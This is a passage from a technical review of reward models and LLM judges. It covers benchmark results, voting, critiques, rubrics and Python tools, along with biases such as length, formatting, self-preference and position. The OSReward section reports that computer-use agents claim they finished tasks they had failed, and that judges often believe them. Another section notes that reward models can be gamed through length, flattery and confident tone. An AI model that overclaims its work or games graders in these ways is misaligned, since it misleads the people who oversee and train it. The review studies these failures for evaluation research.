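The projects also used different training data. When Song and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on the same pairs, the two scored nearly the same. The difference was similarly small between two scalar models that Liu and colleagues trained from the same Gemma model. The pairwise model, which read both responses, averaged 69.0% on their four tests, and the model that read a single response averaged 68.6%. The pairwise model did better on RewardBench (87.1% to 81.7%) but worse on both parts of PPE.

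A developer who needs a separate score for each response probably loses a few points of accuracy on close comparisons and little elsewhere.

### Differences by kind of task

RewardBench 2 reports each domain separately. The table includes LMUnit, a trained judge with 72 billion parameters that came second overall with 82.1%.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
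|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 87.2% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Precise Instructions | 66.3% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Math | 77.6% | 72.7% | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Ties | 81.2% | 90.1% | 81.1% | 83.7% |

**Chat.** The trained models' largest advantage is in Focus, which tests whether a judge notices off-topic answers. Without that domain, Skywork's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.0. PPE's human votes instead test how well a judge predicts ordinary users' preferences. Published results there include 68.3% for Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter scalar model, 68.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 67.1% for GPT-4o, 66.3% for J1-Llama-70B and 64.3% for IRPM-32B. The labels are so noisy that a frontier judge has little room to score higher than the others, and a fairly small scalar model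 does just as well.

Trained scorers have a clear advantage on safety. Skywork's model scored 96.7%, and neither frontier judge in the table reached 90%. People disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse, so a prompted judge has to guess which refusals count as correct on the benchmark, while a trained one can learn this from examples. A trained judge can also lose some of this skill, as one did when Su and colleagues trained it only on math comparisons.

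On math, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 12 points more accurate than Skywork's model, but Claude Opus 4 was slightly less accurate than Skywork's. A model can judge a solution better if it can solve the problem itself, which an 8-billion-parameter model often can't.

*FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on 250 pairs of proofs written in a formal language, with errors planted in five ways. Judges scored each proof separately. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66%, and scored between 52% and 78% on every kind of error. Con-J, the 7-billion-parameter judge from 2024, averaged 52%, ahead of GPT-5.2's 45%, but Con-J's results were very uneven. It got 94% when the error was inserted Python code, which probably looks out of place in a formal proof, and only 20% when the bad proof came with a justification in ordinary language. LMUnit was similarly uneven, with 90% for inserted Python and 14% for long, wordy errors.

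Accuracies this far below 50% suggest that the benchmark counts ties as wrong, so GPT-5.2 may not have done worse than chance. Even so, the trained judges seem to have caught errors that looked odd but missed many that took mathematical understanding to spot.

Results on instruction following differ sharply between two benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Precise Instructions subset of RewardBench 2, but its rank correlation on IF-RewardBench was only 0.133, compared with 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash. If there were no ties, these correlations would mean that Skywork-Reward-V2 ordered about 57% of pairs correctly and Gemini 3 Flash about 76%.

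The instructions in IF-RewardBench contain more than five constraints on average, and many depend on earlier messages or on a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. All the responses to an instruction come from one model, so differences in style give a judge little help. Wen and colleagues conclude that trained reward models generalise poorly. Two trained pairwise judges with 32 billion parameters, RM-R1 and RRM, scored 0.052 and 0.072. Both did worse than Qwen3-32B, which had no judge training, though neither was built on that model.

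Giving judges a checklist helped more than training had. When Wen and colleagues had general-purpose models check each constraint on a list, Qwen3-32B's correlation rose from 0.129 to 0.285, more than twice the best trained model's. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.513 to 0.572, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models at 0.609, compared with 0.755 for human annotators. The trained models judged only overall quality, so a checklist might have helped them too. The judges had more difficulty with constraints on style or social context than with those on length or format.

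### Judging what an agent did on a computer

The OSReward benchmark contains 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. A judge receives the task, the agent's written thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Three people labelled each record separately, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Sun and colleagues tested 27 general-purpose models as judges.

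Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored between 89% and 90%, too close to rank. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 85.9%. Smaller open models scored much lower, down to 69.4% for Qwen3-VL-30B, which accepted nearly every success but also more than half of the failures.

Every judge's most common mistake was to pass a failed attempt, usually by accepting the agent's claim that it had finished. The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts and actions from the record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge received moved it by less than half a point.

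On 284 hard cases, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%. About 70% of these runs were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have been about as accurate. That judge would get only 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Claude Opus 4.8 got 69.7% on this measure too, so it could tell some successes from failures.

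Sun and colleagues also trained two judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. They collected verdicts from strong LLM judges, kept the records on which almost all of those judges agreed, and trained on nearly 100,000 examples that included the judges' reasoning. A later stage of training targeted failed runs that look like successes. OS-Shepherd-35B scored 85.6% on the full set and caught 86.2% of the failures, against 88.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On the hard cases, its balanced accuracy was 64.3%, below Claude Opus 4.8 but above GPT-5.4 (63.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.6%).

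The judges were much worse at grading successful runs, which Sun and colleagues asked them to rate for the agent's efficiency and for how well its actions fitted the user's intent. The measure was recall averaged over the rating levels, so a judge that gave every run the same rating would get about 42%. GPT-5.5 got 63.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 got 60.8%, OS-Shepherd-35B got 56.8% and the 9-billion-parameter version got 49.0%. Most of the judges ranked runs better than they rated them, which matters if a developer wants to use the ratings directly as rewards.

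### What the extra accuracy costs

Judging all 1,019 records once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning can need millions of verdicts, and at these prices a million would cost about $98,000 or $44,000. The OS-Shepherd models cost 30 to 60 times less. Cheap general-purpose models did worse than OS-Shepherd on hard cases. The best one costing under $3 for the full set got 57.0%, compared with 60.2% for OS-Shepherd-9B and 62.7% for OS-Shepherd-35B.

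To train a judge, Sun and colleagues drew their data from about 322,000 verdicts by strong LLM judges, far more than most evaluations need. They have released the data, so other developers don't have to collect verdicts for computer-use tasks. Where preference data already exists, training mostly takes computing time; Song and colleagues, for example, trained IRPM-32B in 656 GPU-hours. Paying for a frontier judge is usually cheaper than training one if a developer only needs to grade a few thousand responses.

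## What makes scores more accurate at the time of scoring?

Developers can make a trained scorer more accurate by using more computation for each score. They can have the model score a response several times and average the results, let it reason before it scores, or give it a list of criteria. Averaging is the most dependable method. Reasoning helps more on some kinds of questions than on others. Good criteria help a great deal, but models often write poor ones.

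### Scoring the same response several times

A generative reward model may give the same poem a 7 on one attempt and an 8 on the next. Averaging the scores from several attempts, often called voting, can separate responses that tie on a single attempt. If one poem gets 7, 7, 8 and 7 and another gets 7, 6, 7 and 7, their first scores tie, but their averages are 7.25 and 6.75. Averaging also makes the scale finer. A single whole-number score from 1 to 10 has 10 possible values, while the average of four such scores has 37 and the average of eight has 73.

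Song and colleagues tested voting with IRPM-32B. Accuracy in the table includes half credit for ties, and the average counts the two parts of PPE as one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, one score | Two scores | Eight scores | Ties, one score | Two scores | Eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 79.6% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| JudgeBench | 74.6% | 75.1% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
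| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| PPE, human preference | 64.3% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0.89% |
| PPE, correctness | 70.0% | 74.5% | 77.3% | 10.4% | 2.6% | 0.73% |
| Average | 77.2% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 8.2% | 2.3% | 0.47% |

Breaking ties explains only part of the gain from averaging scores. The model tied 5.1% of the pairs on RM-Bench, so breaking ties could have added at most 2.6 points. Averaging two scores added 4.4 points, so it must also have corrected some pairs that a single score put in the wrong order.

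Averaging several scores for the same response can make the result more accurate because it reduces random variation. If a poem's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of $k$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ points. Suppose a model's scores over many attempts average 7.2 for the better of two poems and 6.8 for the other. Ignoring rounding, one score per poem ranks them correctly about 61% of the time, eight scores 79% and 32 scores 95%. But if the model's long-run averages favour the worse poem, averaging more scores makes the error more likely. With the same 0.4-point gap, one score per poem would rank them correctly 39% of the time, and 32 scores only 5%.

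Voting over several sampled judgements makes DeepSeek-GRM more accurate, but most of the gain only makes up for accuracy lost to random sampling. Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 67.9% with one sampled judgement, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, a single judgement reached 69.9%, only 0.7 points below eight sampled judgements.

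Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, found a larger gain with a 4-billion-parameter pointwise scorer. They used greedy decoding (temperature 0) for single judgements, and accuracy over five benchmarks still rose from 77.4% with one score to 79.2% with two and 80.2% with four. The gains were largest on the benchmarks that make no allowance for ties, so part of the improvement probably comes from how those benchmarks count ties.

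Voting helps only when scores differ between attempts. Liu and colleagues also tested a hybrid with a scalar output layer. Voting over eight samples improved it by only 0.3 points, because its scores barely changed even when its critiques varied a lot. Voting over eight judgements improved DeepSeek-GRM by 1.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 2.7 points after reinforcement learning, although a single sampled judgement was about equally accurate at both stages. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made its judgements more useful when combined.

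### Discarding poor critiques

A plain average gives poor critiques as much weight as good ones, so Liu and colleagues trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to filter the critiques before the vote. This scalar model, also built on Gemma-2-27B, reads DeepSeek-GRM's principles and critique and estimates whether the resulting scores put the right response first. The researchers trained it on earlier judgements, which they labelled correct or incorrect by comparing them with the known preferences.

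DeepSeek-GRM writes its judgements, the filter keeps the half with the highest estimates, and a program adds up the scores from the remaining judgements.

| Method | Eight judgements | 32 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Voting after filtering | 72.0% | 72.8% |

Eight filtered judgements were more accurate than 32 unfiltered ones, so filtering is a better use of computation than adding more votes. But the filter can't replace voting, because accuracy was lower when it kept only the best of the 32 judgements (71.5%) than when it kept eight (72.7%) or 16 (72.8%).

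Some of the gain may come from combining two different kinds of reward model. The filter's largest gain over plain voting, 2.8 points, was on PPE's questions with checkable answers, where a scalar model trained from the same Gemma model had already done much better than DeepSeek-GRM.

Liu and colleagues also found that 32 votes by the 27-billion-parameter model were about as accurate on RewardBench as a single judgement by a 671-billion-parameter one. Voting doesn't save compute here, because the larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the smaller one has to write 32 critiques.

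### Reasoning before the score

Song and colleagues tested what the critique contributes by training a version of their 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a score without a critique. Average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench fell from 74.0% to 71.6%, with a drop of 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 3.6 points on JudgeBench (about 13 of 350 pairs).

In one example, a question asks for the wavelength of a photon with a given frequency. The response names the right option, B, but then multiplies the speed of light by the frequency instead of dividing by it, and finally chooses A. The critique identifies both the wrong formula and the contradiction, and the response gets a 2.0.

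The critiques also seem to match the scores that follow them. When GPT-5 guessed the scores from 2,000 critiques, its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real scores. This is good evidence that readers can rely on a critique to explain its score, but a mistaken critique followed by an equally mistaken score would also pass this test.

The kind of reasoning also affects accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained pairwise judges from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason broadly, deeply or both. To make broad critiques, they sampled several critiques of the same pair, split them into separate points, merged the duplicates and dropped the rarest points. To make deep critiques, they had a model solve the problem first and then rewrite a few of the points using its solution. The judge trained to do both learned from broad critiques of preference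 questions, where the better response is a matter of taste, and deep critiques of questions with correct answers.

| Critiques used in training | Preference, after fine-tuning | Correctness, after fine-tuning | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
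| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After fine-tuning, each style made judgments more accurate on the kind of question it suited, but less accurate on the other kind. When a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan was a puppet of Pakistan, the broad judge identified that one response was in English and preferred the Japanese one, while the deep judge focused on the history and chose the English one. On a chemistry question, the deep judge worked out which reaction would occur and chose the right answer, while the broad judge wrongly chose the other response because it covered more options.

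Zhang and colleagues conclude that broad reasoning suits preference tasks and deep reasoning suits correctness tasks. Their results after reinforcement learning support only the second claim, because broad reasoning still did badly on correctness but deep reasoning now matched it on preference. A developer who could choose only one style should therefore choose deep reasoning.

The mixed judge was the best on both, and not because it wrote more. Its critiques averaged 731 tokens, compared with 824 for the broad judge and 702 for the deep one. It also learned to match its style to the type of question. Its reasoning had the intended style 73% of the time after fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning, even though the reward depended only on the final verdict.

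### Reasoning only when unsure

Many comparisons are easy enough to judge without a critique. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single Qwen3 model to judge pairs with or without one. The model first reads both responses and assigns a probability to each of the letters A and B. If it is confident, the verdict is final. Otherwise, a program adds "tie" to the prompt, a word the model has learned to treat as an instruction to reason step by step.

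The model reasons only if the program finds two signs of doubt. The first is a small gap between the probabilities of A and B. The second is a noticeable amount of probability on other words, which suggests that the model is not ready to answer. The threshold for each sign is its average value on training examples that the model judged correctly.

| 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
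|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Always reasons | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| Reasons when unsure | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 84.3% |
| Tokens saved by reasoning only when unsure | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

Reasoning selectively therefore kept all of the accuracy but saved only a modest amount of time. A quick verdict took about 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one about 27, but the model still reasoned through about 61% of the pairs, so the average time per comparison fell only from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. It saved almost no time on JudgeBench, where the questions are difficult. Only 214 of the 5,687 quick verdicts it kept were wrong.

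Reasoning sometimes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. On JudgeBench, the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong in 18.1% of cases, while the reverse happened in 25.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink some questions, and they calculate that choosing the right mode for every question would give 90.3% accuracy. However, the 18.1% and 25.7% figures are almost exactly what would result if the two verdicts were right or wrong independently of each other. Many of the reversals could therefore be due to chance, in which case no rule for choosing the mode could get close to 90.3%.

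Wu and colleagues tested only pairwise verdicts. A pointwise scorer could use a similar rule, perhaps by reasoning only when its probabilities are spread over several scores. However, its confidence in a score wouldn't directly show whether it could tell apart two responses of similar quality.

### Writing the criteria first

Without explicit criteria, a model may judge one poem on its rhythm and the next on its humour. Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether criteria, which they call principles, would help existing models. They had GPT-4o write principles and score responses by them, four times per example. They then made a filtered set of the principles that had led to scores matching the known preference.

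| Model and principles | RewardBench, hard chat | PPE, instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

The principles GPT-4o wrote for itself helped it only after they were filtered. But the filter used the right answers, which a scorer doesn't have when it judges a new response. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o sometimes writes useful principles, but not how to recognise them without those answers. To address this, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles. Without principles, its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% with one judgement and from 70.6% to 68.0% with eight.

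Pointwise scorers can also apply different criteria to different responses, as PaTaRM sometimes does. CE-RM, which Hu and colleagues released in January 2026, avoids this by writing the criteria from the request alone. It then judges every response by the same list, giving a sub-score for each criterion and an overall score from 0 to 10 in half points. Hu and colleagues also tried steps of 0.1, but those scores often had no clear basis in the evaluation.

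They first tested the idea on Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model.

| Criteria | RewardBench (2 responses per request) | RewardBench 2 (4 responses) | RM-Bench (6 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Written separately for each response | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Written once for the request | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

Across three benchmarks, the advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of responses rose. This fits the explanation, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

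More than half of the variation in a smaller model's scores came from its choice of criteria, both before and after training. When an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored a response repeatedly under one set of criteria, the variance of its scores was 0.62, compared with 1.42 when it wrote new criteria each time. Training reduced these variances to 0.18 and 0.44.

CE-RM trains on about 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, it writes four sets of criteria and scores both responses twice under each set. A set's reward is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. If the preferred response gets 8 and 7 and the other gets 7 and 6, the preferred response wins three of the four comparisons, so the set's reward is 0.75. Each evaluation's reward is calculated the same way, using only the comparisons that include it.

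Better evaluation contributed more than the trained criteria to Hu and colleagues' results, although they emphasise the criteria. The model averaged 76.5% on the three benchmarks in the table above before reinforcement learning. This rose to 80.0% when the fully trained model evaluated responses by the earlier model's criteria, and to 81.1% when it used its own criteria.

### Letting a program check the rules

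Language models are bad at counting, so a good criterion doesn't help if the judge can't tell whether a response meets it. In October 2026, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, introduced ReVeR, a pointwise scorer that can run Python programs. It writes a rubric from the instruction alone and divides it into hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, and principles, which it meets to some degree. The judge then marks each response separately, with 0 or 1 for a hard rule and 0 to 100 for a principle. A formula combines the marks:

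$$S = h + \frac{m}{101}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hard rules the response meets, and $m$ is its average mark for the principles. Dividing by 101 keeps the second part below 1, so the principles can never outweigh a hard rule.

Suppose a user asks for an eight-line poem that contains the word "bowl", and the principles are vividness and optimism. A poem that meets both rules and gets 60 and 50 for the principles, an average of 55, scores 2 + 55/101, or 2.54. A far better poem that contains "bowl" but has nine lines might get 95 for each principle, but it scores only 1 + 95/101, or 1.94. This works well when the user really means the instructions, but one mistaken hard rule can outweigh any difference in quality.

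In Liu and Wang's example, a user asked for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appeared at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR ran a program to count them and gave the first response 3.10 and the second 2.00. Rubric-ARM, a pairwise judge without tools, had written the same rule but chose the response with 13 on all three attempts, regardless of the order in which the responses were presented.

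ReVeR has 4 billion parameters and averaged 69.1% over eleven sets of test pairs, with ties counted as errors. RRM, a 32-billion-parameter pairwise judge, averaged 65.8%. With five judgements per response, ReVeR reached 73.8%, higher than the 71.7% its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached with one judgement.

Its lead was clearest on pairs built from IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints, where it scored 83.3%. Another trained judge with tools, TIR-Judge-8B, scored 83.0%, and no judge without tools scored above 70.8%. The untrained base model scored 70.7% with the same tools and procedure, so access to Python wasn't enough by itself.

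Hu and colleagues found that tools improved judgements of math, code and facts but made judgements of general chat worse. ReVeR was also weaker on chat, scoring 85.4% on RewardBench's chat section, compared with 95.3% for the best 32-billion-parameter judges.

### How far model-written criteria fall short

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of criteria using human-written ones. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 1,147 instructions, without seeing the responses. Pairwise judges then compared two responses to each instruction using no rubric, their own rubric, or the annotators' rubric.

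| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges were 22 to 28 points less accurate with their own rubrics than with human ones, and the gap was about as large for the strongest models as for the weakest. Sampling more rubrics didn't close it. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed near 57% even with 32 of its own rubrics, but reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

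The models tended to miss what the instruction left unsaid. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded a response that asked for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3% and calculated an answer.

The benchmark partly explains the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges scored below 50% without a rubric. The human rubrics may also have given the judges the standards that the annotators applied. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. A score so far below chance suggests that the model consistently applied a different standard for what to refuse,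 and that the human rubric corrected this. Human rubrics would probably help less on ordinary requests.

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. One judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. A fixed formula like ReVeR's prevents this mistake because the judge only marks the criteria and the formula weighs them.

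Training narrows the gap a little. After distillation, ReVeR's rubrics contained 31% of the experts' criteria on RubricBench's chat prompts and 47% on its instruction-following prompts, somewhat more than the rubrics of two earlier rubric-writing models. Liu and Wang then used reinforcement learning to reward rubrics that led to correct verdicts. Average accuracy on the eleven test sets rose by 1.0 point, but the shares of expert criteria fell to 27% and 39%.

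This seems to have happened because ties earned no reward. Two responses often meet the same hard rules but rarely get identical marks for principles, so the model learned to write fewer hard rules and more principles. Some of the rules it dropped were plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. A developer who relies on the rubric to explain a score may therefore prefer the slightly less accurate version.

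### The time each method takes

Sharing criteria across responses adds little compute when there are many responses. For eight responses to one request, CE-RM writes one set of criteria and eight evaluations. Voting takes much more compute because every extra vote needs another critique.

Song and colleagues timed three reward models, all built on Qwen3-32B, while each supplied rewards for the same policy training on the same hardware.

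| Reward model | Scoring time per training step | Whole reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, scalar | 133 seconds | 38 hours |
| IRPM, pointwise with critiques | 210 seconds | 47 hours |
| RM-R1, pairwise with critiques | 560 seconds | 108 hours |

Scoring took only about 1.6 times as long with written critiques as with the scalar model, but more than four times as long with pairwise comparisons. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, but it saved 61 hours in the first policy run alone.

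Voting can quickly eliminate that speed advantage. If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of judgements, two IRPM scores per response would take 420 seconds per step, still less than the pairwise model, but three would take 630. Two scores raise accuracy by 2.4 points, more than half of the 4.2-point gain from eight, with a quarter of the computation.

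## What makes the scores wrong?

Voting reduces random variation in a judge's scores, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Some of these errors come from a lack of knowledge. For example, a judge might accept 7 as the square root of 36, a mistake that a stronger model would probably catch. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such errors from biases, in which something irrelevant to quality, such as bold type, changes the verdict. A biased judge can still do well on a benchmark whose examples don't trigger the bias.

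### Length and polished style

A reward model can learn to reward length itself because the chosen responses in preference data tend to be longer than the rejected ones. It can learn to reward formatting or a confident tone in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues measured how easily such features mislead a judge. They took human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both responses so that one feature favoured the worse response. To test formatting, for instance, it made the better response plainer and the worse one more polished. The researchers kept only the rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label.

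The table's three middle columns show the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. The last two show accuracy before and after the change, across all the biases that apply to that judge.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, LLM judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 83.9% | 81.8% |
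| o4-mini, LLM judge | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, LLM judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 75.8% | 65.5% |
| Selene-1-Mini 8B, generative | 23.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 75.2% | 60.8% |
| Auto-J 13B, generative | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 65.6% | 44.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The middle columns make the stronger judges look more biased than they are, because verdicts also changed in the other direction. Across all the tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. Auto-J's numbers were 1,149 and 201, and its accuracy fell by 21 points, to below chance. However, the filter may make the strong judges look better than they are. Of the 500 length pairs, 209 failed it, and some of those may be pairs on which the longer response also misled Gemini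 2.5 Pro.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training a generative judge may encourage it to rely on superficial features. Their evidence is weak, because the trained generative judges they tested have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Selene, the most robust of them, lost about as many correct verdicts overall as the untrained Qwen3-8B (23.9% against 22.2%). Zhou and colleagues also say that reasoning protects judges, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, did as well overall as the reasoning model o4-mini.

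They report that training the judge on pairs in which the rejected response has the misleading feature reduces the biases and largely preserves accuracy. A simpler measure is to add an instruction to the prompt. Song and colleagues tell IRPM not to let length affect its judgement, but they don't measure whether this helps.

Correcting only for length may replace that bias with another. Long responses also tend to sound confident and agree with the user, so a reward model that can no longer use length can still fit its training labels by rewarding those features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes. A developer who corrects for length should therefore test for both afterwards.

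### A model's own writing

Language models tend to overrate text that they, or closely related models, wrote. This is hard to measure because a model may deserve the high scores it gives itself. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each judge gives its own answers to medical questions with the rank outside judges give them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

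Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the self-preference bias. The rest probably comes from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that they had picked from a shared list, so there was no prose style to recognise. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own sets. Labelling a set "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, whichever model had picked it. Hiding the author therefore prevents the self-preference caused by labels, but a judge may still favour familiar writing.

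Explicit criteria don't remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether programs would pass particular tests, then checked the answers by running the code. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

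GPT-5's ratio was 20, partly because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15. The practical effect is smaller than the ratio suggests, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly. On simple rules such as "no commas", most judges' ratios were only slightly above 1, and many of those differences could be due to chance.

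Self-preference had a clearer effect on overall scores in HealthBench, a test of medical chat with subjective criteria. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own responses about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma-4B gave its own almost 11. Llama judges showed no strong self-preference. The reference scores came from a vote of five large models, not from doctors, so these figures depend on how accurate that vote was.

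A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it requires running five models. Having judges reason more did not help on the simple rules. Developers can also drop criteria on which judges often disagree, since those were the most prone to self-preference.

The bias matters most when a developer compares different models. In a GRPO group, one policy writes all the responses, so the bias cancels out if every response receives the same bonus. But if responses that resemble the scorer's own writing receive a larger bonus, training would push the policy towards that style.

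### Errors from judging responses together

When a judge reads several responses at once, their order can affect the verdict. Zhou and colleagues put the better response first, then swapped the two. The swap made 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts wrong, compared with 25.4% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the second response, as if the second corrected the first. This changed 33.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts and 11.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

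Judging each pair in both orders shows whether a judge has position bias, and rewarding the judge for consistency, as Whitehouse and colleagues did with J1, reduces that bias somewhat.

Order should matter in larger sets too. A listwise judge writes its scores one after another, so the score for the third poem depends partly on what the model has already written about the first two. Four poems have 24 possible orders, too many to try routinely, so it is more practical to shuffle the set a few times and average the scores. A poem's averaged score can still change when a different poem joins the set.

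Pointwise scoring avoids all these errors because the model is given only one response. It also weakens self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found was significantly stronger when judges compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. This may be because a model can identify its own writing more easily next to another response. Preferences for length and style remain, as the results for Skywork's scalar model show.

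### Errors from judging one response alone

A scorer that sees one response at a time may fail to separate two responses that differ slightly. Its scores bunch at a few values. IRPM's prompt allows scores from 0.0 to 10.0, which is 101 values at one decimal place. If the model used every value equally often and scored the responses in a pair independently, about 1% of pairs would tie. In fact, 8.2% tied, about what 12 equally used values would produce. The model probably uses fewer than 12, because the better response in a pair should usually score higher, which makes ties less likely than independent scoring would.

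The prompt may contribute to this, because it describes five bands, such as "good" for 6 to 8 and "excellent" for 8 to 10, but gives no guidance on choosing between 7.2 and 7.6. Once a model has placed a poem in the "good" band, little in the prompt would lead it to write anything but a familiar number. Voting or using the expected score separates most of the tied responses.

A more serious error is a high score for a response with no content. A response might promise to work through a problem step by step and then stop, or restate the question in confident, well-organised prose. Both responses in a preference pair are usually real attempts, so the scorer has had little chance to learn that empty responses deserve a low score. Its critique may include praise for the clear structure but no check that the response contains an answer. The problem would usually be obvious if the scorer compared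 the empty response with a real answer. Developers can add empty responses to the training data as rejected examples, and a program can reject responses that lack a required answer.

Detail that adds nothing causes a milder form of the same problem. When Zhou and colleagues added numbers and technical terms to the worse response and removed them from the better one, 75.1% of Auto-J's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 7.9% for Skywork's scalar model and 1.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This form seems largely solved in strong judges.

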